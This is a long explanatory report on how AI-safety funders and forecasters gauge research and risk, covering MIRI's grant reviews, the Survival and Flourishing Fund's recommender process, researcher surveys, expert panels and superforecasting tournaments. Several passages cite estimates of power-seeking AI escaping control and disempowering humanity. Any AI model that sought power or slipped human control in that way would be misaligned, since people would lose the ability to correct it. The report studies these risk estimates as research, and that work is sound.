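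MIRI began by choosing five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for new hires. Four of the results existed as papers, and two of the funder's technical advisers reviewed each paper. The advisers were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

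The fifth result, called logical induction, was a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. When all the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisers discussed them at a day-long meeting. Dewey had done similar work before taking the job, when he helped the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, run a 2015 call for proposals to which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

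The advisers were mostly unimpressed by the work. One summary of their view was that the papers and results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI, so that judgment looks sound so far.

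The first judgment is harder to assess. Before the review, MIRI predicted that readers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was right, the readers' reaction was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to its method.

The advisers had recently helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research programme based on existing machine learning. MIRI (2016) mentioned the funder's interest in supporting work on those problems and called its early grants in the field promising. The four advisers could be expected to prefer their own approach, but they also understood the purpose of MIRI's work better than most academics did. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic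 of them.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead, mainly because it doubted the research. But it thought its assessment might be wrong, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people took an interest. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for staff time spent on the review. In its account of its next grant, Open Philanthropy added that it had also wanted to avoid signalling a strong endorsement, a reason that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post later emphasised.

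That grant came in 2017 and was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) had received a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that no outside academic had seen the year before. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The funder's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the review made it seem more plausible that MIRI's work could be extremely valuable. The funder had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI.

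The review was therefore one of two main reasons MIRI's yearly funding rose two and a half times. This is a rare documented case of instrumental use. MIRI might have received far less if Open Philanthropy had approached a different researcher or stopped after the first round.

Reviewers of the funder's own reports usually had less effect on a particular grant, but readers could sometimes check how the author answered them. Open Philanthropy links to economists' reviews of Davidson's 2021 report on economic growth, including his discussions with some of the sceptics. Shah recalled that the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI included Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and worried far more about the risk than Carlsmith did. Beckstead found the reviews helpful to varying degrees, but said none would have won a large prize in his competition.

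### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its advisers a more formal role. In one round, six "recommenders" advised Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They read the applications and estimated how much good each extra dollar to each applicant would do. For example, the first $100,000 might allow a small group to survive, while a fifth $100,000 might add very little. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their estimates during the round.

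The funders then decided how much to rely on each recommender. An algorithm combined all these figures by going through the recommenders in turn, each time assigning some money to the application that recommender valued most at that point. In at least one round, the funders could then adjust the results.

Suppose three recommenders have $600,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000, and the funder trusts them equally. Two of them think one applicant's research is worthless, while the third thinks it is by far the best proposal. A majority vote would give that applicant nothing. Under the fund's process, the third recommender gets two turns and can give the applicant $200,000. An applicant with an unpopular view therefore needs to convince only one recommender. The drawback is that one recommender's mistake can be enough to fund bad work.

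The choice of recommenders matters because each one can direct a large sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $10–20 million in the main part of its 2026 round, using six recommenders. If the funder trusted them equally, each would direct between $1.7 million and $3.3 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) named nine of the previous year's twelve recommenders, and the other three chose to stay anonymous. Two of the six recommenders in the main part of that round, Soares and Malo Bourgon, help lead MIRI. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted MIRI's research in 2016, so an applicant that one funder found unconvincing might have had a much better chance with the other. Publishing the names lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, which they couldn't do with the private advice Open Philanthropy often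 relied on.

### Do researchers drift towards a funder's views?

Yudkowsky thinks money distorts research even when nobody gives an order. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he described two ways this could happen. A funder may select people who already agree with it, and researchers who depend on it may learn what it likes to hear. He didn't estimate how much each contributes.

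A funder's choice of grantees can change a field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose half of 100 researchers share a funder's view of AI, and the funder supports 40% of those who agree with it and 20% of those who don't. It funds 20 researchers who agree and 10 who disagree, so two-thirds of its grantees share its view, even though all of them are sincere. Other researchers may mistake this for growing agreement among experts.

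Open Philanthropy's staff tried to stop grantees from copying their views. Shah remembers asking a staff member for their opinion while he was working at the Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy supported. The staff member refused, because they didn't want grantees to fit their beliefs to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating, and argued that he and his colleagues were far too opinionated to adopt someone else's views without questioning them.

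His story is good evidence that at least one member of staff took the danger seriously. It doesn't show that the precaution worked, and Shah accepts that researchers may have conformed anyway. Grantees could also read many of the staff's estimates in the funder's published reports. More recently, Coefficient Giving told applicants to its AI governance call that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve their odds, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Even if staff keep quiet about a belief, the funder can still favour people who happen to share it.

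Shah suspects that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money. He sees the same deference among Yudkowsky's admirers. If Shah is right, spreading grants among more funders would solve only part of the problem, since researchers could still copy whichever thinkers they most admired.

Some grants also went to people who disagreed with the funder or with one another. Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other, from the research organisation RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. The funder chose these examples itself, so they can't show how often it turned down people with awkward views.

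MIRI is a better test because the funder recorded its reasoning at the time. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and counted this in favour of the grant because it wanted more variety in the field. It increased its support the following year. But it also counted MIRI's undiplomatic communication against the group, and worried that this made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the risks. A group that wanted more money therefore had a reason to soften its tone, even if it was free to keep its opinions.

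Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters had sensed that the funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted low estimates of AI progress. A commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2020 report had predicted $1 billion training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run in 2030 to cost only $100 million. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have given figures closer to Cotra's. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might have been honest and badly wrong.

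A direct test would compare researchers' estimates before and after they received a grant with those of similar people who didn't. Someone would have to record the first estimates before anyone knew who would get the money.

Another commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wished that people would more often publish "hashes" of beliefs they can't disclose. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check a later published version against it. A funder could write down its estimates before making grants, publish the hash, and release the estimates when the grants ended. Grantees couldn't copy the estimates in the meantime, and the funder could later prove what it had believed.

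## Surveys and expert panels

A funder that worries about hearing its own views repeated can survey people who have never applied to it for money. A survey reaches thousands of them at modest cost, but it measures what a profession believes, which may be wrong.

Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know what researchers believe. An official drafting a rule on training data may want to know whether researchers would support it, and a funder recruiting for AI safety may want to know how many think the subject deserves more attention. A good survey measures these opinions directly. It can't establish when AI will outperform people, because it collects only the guesses of people who know the technology well but mostly have no training in forecasting.

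### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022, 738 of them took part, a response rate of 17%.

For the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals. They found 20,066 email addresses, about 1,600 of which didn't work, and received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would have no special reason to reply. Offering $50 had raised the response rate substantially in a small trial, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace in October 2025, puts the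 payments at about $100,000, not counting staff time. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
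| Median chance that it is extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart and between which ChatGPT came out. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. If the 2022 date had been a careful estimate, one year's news should rarely have changed it so much. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, although the average fell from 14% to 9%.

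AI Impacts has been slow to publish the results of the 2024 survey. In its latest blog post, from October 2025, it described them as "coming soon".

### How wording changes the answers

In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the answer was about 120 years. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. A funder that relied on the survey for timing might make very different plans depending on which date it used.

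The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was still 69 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

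Forecasts differed even with whether respondents answered in years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was by each of a set of dates. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

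The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment. An analyst has to choose a curve shape and a way to combine differing forecasts, so the result depends partly on the analyst's choices.

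The extinction questions have a similar problem. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is across the group, not within any individual's answers.

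This makes it hard to interpret a change from one survey to the next. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey with a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, but doesn't say who ran it. Even if it was AI Impacts' fourth round, the result wouldn't show that researchers had become more worried, because one of the 2023 wordings had already produced 10%. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, so funders had no professional consensus to adopt.

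A decision-maker can rely more on findings that hold under every wording. The expected date for all tasks got closer between 2022 and 2023, since the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The median probability of an outcome like extinction was at least 5% in every version. A decision that depends on whether the date is 2047 or 2060 needs better evidence than these surveys provide.

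### Who replied, and what AI Impacts asked them

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections to the 2023 survey from several researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply than senior people, who get a lot of email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. They have no comparable finding for people who publish at the ethics conferences, who might well have different priorities.

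Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

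Critics suspect that AI Impacts' respondents were also unusually worried. Grace replies that only about 10% had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction.

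These replies make a large bias unlikely, but they concern people who took part, and 85% of the researchers didn't. Of those who did, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for the whole profession would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents did the same. A fairly small difference between the two groups could therefore lower the headline figure, though perhaps only to 3%, which would change few decisions.

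Other critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part and complained that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. The question about long-run outcomes did include that assumption, but the extinction questions didn't, and their medians were just as high or higher. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace accepts a related criticism, that it is misleading to report the result simply as a 5% chance of extinction, because "disempowerment" covers outcomes in which people survive and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

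Some people may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an earlier study by other researchers, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her result, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Also, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't.

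Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. He doesn't think most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather funders paid for one. Grace largely agrees, and recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis. She defends the survey on the grounds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refuted that claim, which was about what researchers believe.

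### University College London's open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that it was a mistake to ask for probabilities at all, because forecasts hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. They did not pay respondents, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

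They report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey. The higher figure includes all 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one includes only the responses the team analysed. Both rates are lower than the one for AI Impacts' own survey, so the risk of bias was greater.

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. After trying automated methods, the researchers sorted the answers by hand.

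| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention the subject receives. The figure is evidence against the view that most AI researchers worry about extinction above all else. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because that survey asked how likely extinction is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked about researchers' greatest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is almost sure that fake videos will disrupt elections may well name the videos as her greatest worry. Her answers would then match the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey and place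 her among the 97% who named something other than existential risk in the other.

AI Impacts' respondents showed the same pattern when they rated eleven dangers. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals people had set badly ranked seventh for extreme concern. The two surveys would really disagree only if University College London had asked for the probability of extinction and received answers far below 5%.

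The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment to existential risk would give up to 10.4%, about as much as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because one answer could go into several categories. Combining the categories for misuse would also produce a larger figure, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

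The two surveys suit different users. A funder comparing AI safety with other causes needs to know how likely and how severe each danger is, which a list of greatest worries doesn't show. An official drafting a rule on training data would learn more from University College London's survey. Only one in four of its respondents thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some restriction.

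### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out both what people believe and who is right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) launched LEAP, a three-year project that surveys the same people every month. The answers to many of its questions will be known within a few years, so the institute can compare the forecasts with what happened.

The panel began with more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its experts are a much more mixed group than the authors AI Impacts surveyed. Of the 277 who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The economists may understand the spread of a new technology better than AI researchers do, but they probably know less about what the next model will be able to do.

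Repeating a survey with the same people shows whether individuals have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one level.

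The same 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened by 2100, the median year was 2050. The experts' figures put the overall chance at 50% around 2057, rather than 2050, because the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

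A looser definition of AGI gives a very different answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents thought it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll was small, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

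The panel's conditional forecasts may be the most useful to a policymaker. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated, under two scenarios, the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In one scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and in the other it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

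| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the speed of progress caused the whole difference, a policy that made rapid progress ten percentage points less likely would cut the risk this century by about 0.8 percentage points. That assumption is uncertain, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways. However, forecasters argued that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

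To calculate an overall risk from the table, a reader also needs the probability of rapid progress. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030, but that figure does not measure this probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

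### Where the experts have been wrong

The panel's known errors about AI's abilities have all been underestimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast that the best score on one coding benchmark would be 33% in 2030. A model matched that score soon after the survey closed.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, by 2030. The median answer was 20%, according to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software used to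 check the proof, confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI Impacts' respondents had done no better in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics.

One such event doesn't discredit a 20% forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more telling. This time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

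METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) later found that time horizons at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew equally fast after May, it would pass eight hours in about October 2026 and reach nearly 14 hours by the end of the year. Even the median superforecaster hadn't expected it to reach eight hours until 2028.

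These cases give a funder reason to expect the panel's dates for new abilities to be late, and to check whether its own plans would survive if those abilities arrived several years early. They don't show that the panel's dates are late for everything, because the cases all concern technical ability, and people are more likely to publicise surprising results than forecasts that came true.

### AI and man-made epidemics

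The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers put strong safeguards on their models.

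Most of the experts didn't expect models to do so well on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025, before the institute published the study.

The mistake about timing mattered less than it would have in an ordinary forecast, because the experts had estimated the risk both with and without the new ability. An official could switch from one estimate to the other. By the experts' figures, the safeguards would then lower the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points, saving at least 1,100 lives a year on average. The official could compare that benefit with the cost of screening, even without knowing when the next model would arrive.

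The estimates still depend on how much success on a written test helps someone make a weapon, and the experts were guessing about that too. Even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 67 years on average, so it could take decades to find out whether the experts were right.

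## Forecasts bought from people with track records

A client who can't wait decades to check a forecast can ask about events due within months or a few years and hire people who have forecast many such events well. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, sells superforecasters' work. Metaculus offers similar services, as does Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

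### How to order and score a forecast

The invented foundation is paying $60,000 for twelve forecasts, or $5,000 each. It wants to know whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, but nobody could score the answer because people would disagree about what counts as most of the research. The foundation and the forecasting company therefore have to agree on a test and a date. They might ask whether any leading AI company will have published figures by 31 December 2030 showing that AI agents complete more than half of its research tasks without help. They also have to decide how to score the question if no company publishes figures. If that counts as a "no", the forecast will partly be a prediction of how secretive the companies are.

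The forecasting company then picks people with good track records. Each of them researches the question and gives a probability with reasons, and the company pools their answers. For a team's forecast on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median probability. When the answer is a number, such as the cost of a training run, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of values, and Metaculus averages these distributions.

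The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is (0.7 − 1)², if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

This rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, has an expected score of 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

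Averaging forecasts also tends to help. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 90%, and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. An average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

An accurate forecast is little help to a client who asked the wrong question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find better questions by interviewing experts about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their own forecasts. By this measure, the average new question to be answered by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The group was small, but a gap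 that wide suggests that a lot of public forecasting goes into questions that matter little.

### What Metaculus sells

Metaculus sells services that suit different clients. A private copy of its website makes sense for a company whose staff know things that outsiders don't, because they can combine what they know by forecasting there. A workshop is better when experts and the people affected by a decision need to work out where they disagree. A foundation with a question about public events would usually do better to hire the Pro Forecasters.

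For the 2025 *Research Agencies Outlook*, Coefficient Giving's Abundance & Growth Fund bought forecasts of the National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation budgets for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. The two agencies are among the world's largest public funders of basic research. The Pro Forecasters expected both to avoid deep cuts. They thought the National Science Foundation was at greater risk in 2026, because the House and Senate proposals for it were $2 billion apart. They expected the result to be closer to the Senate's proposal, which kept funding roughly where it was.

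Metaculus published the eight-page report on 16 September 2025, two weeks before the 2026 fiscal year began. A funder could have used it to decide whether to prepare emergency support for laboratories. Metaculus describes the forecasts as important to scientists, institutions and policymakers, but doesn't say what the fund did with them.

The events in that report are close enough for the client to check the forecasts. Metaculus also worked with the website Our World in Data on a 65-page report in which Pro Forecasters predicted 30 measures of human progress. Some of those forecasts are for a century ahead, so today's readers probably won't live to see whether they were right.

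### Hypermind and the mathematics test

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI's research five years earlier, opened a contest to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. His research group had created one of them, MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years, and each question had $5,000 in prizes.

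Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts, apparently by paying Hypermind directly. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a $147,180 contract in March 2021 that may have covered them, though it doesn't mention Steinhardt. He later guessed that the main effect of Open Philanthropy's involvement was that he used Hypermind instead of Good Judgment.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

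| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered scores as high as those on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. The MATH miss was partly bad luck, because the best score was published on the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the developers had published a day later, the forecast would have looked slightly optimistic. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low, which luck doesn't explain. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, when the best score in June was 69.6%. They expected 52% in 2025, and by then a model had scored 97% on a 500-problem version of the test.

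Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions, and critics complained that it paid badly. Steinhardt got a better check on whether these problems mattered by paying Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and a model reached that score four years early.

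Still, the forecasts were useful to Steinhardt. He had expected MATH to stay hard for AI for some time, and he was surprised in 2021 that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. He called this a big update. The forecast was far too low, but it moved his own expectations in the right direction. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have been further off than the forecasters.

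In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year, with his reasons. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell near the middle of his range, and that the Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated the MMLU result. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their central MMLU estimate of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

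The forecasts were used conceptually. They changed Steinhardt's expectations, and their failure influenced other people, including a participant in a later tournament who cited the 12.7% forecast as a warning not to underestimate progress again. There is no sign that any grant depended on the forecasts.

### The AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus did less well in a larger set of forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The tournament had 111 questions on computing hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic effects, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel, and Open Philanthropy gave it a $121,124 contract for a joint tournament with Metaculus on the same themes.

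Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used a logarithmic rule to score Metaculus's forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. The forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 30% scored below zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The tournament questions may have been harder than usual, or the prize money may not have attracted enough careful work.

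The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. A funder who looked only at the overall result would have missed the error most relevant to AI safety.

Prieto doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI. One group of questions was based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another was based on the number of new papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Questions like these are attractive to tournament organizers because they are easy to write and settle.

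Prieto doesn't connect the forecasts to any grant, but he later helped write Coefficient Giving's last call for forecasting projects, which asked for relevance as well as accuracy.

Since then, forecasts of benchmark scores have sometimes been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents seem to have relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

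### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment had its superforecasters write reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and give their own probability for each of the six steps in its argument. They also answered three questions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and one about the chance that it will escape control and cause an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, multiplied the superforecasters' median answers together.

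| Event by 2070 | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecasters' medians multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI causes $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | about 10% |
| It takes all power from humanity | 5.4% | about 0.5% |

The two sides hardly disagree about the first event. But if AI did a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thought there was a 40% chance that humanity would then lose power completely, while the superforecasters' figures imply about 5%, so this step is their main disagreement. A funder who wanted to settle the dispute would learn more from research on how societies would respond to a large AI disaster than from another study of when advanced AI will arrive.

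The 0.5% figure is a rough guide, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median forecaster's overall view. Carlsmith notes that the superforecasters' overall estimate was somewhat different. The reviewers also had to consider whether they had really imagined the earlier steps coming true. Yudkowsky thinks that failing to imagine this makes such estimates too low. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved much sooner, so nobody knows how reliable they are on events in 2070.

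The review could have informed how much Open Philanthropy chose to spend on AI risk, since preventing a catastrophe one-tenth as likely is worth much less money. The organisation's spending on AI safety later rose sharply, so if the review influenced the budget at all, other considerations outweighed it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison of superforecasters and experts, which it describes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views would change one another's minds, and whether those who were right about the near future agreed about the distant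 one.

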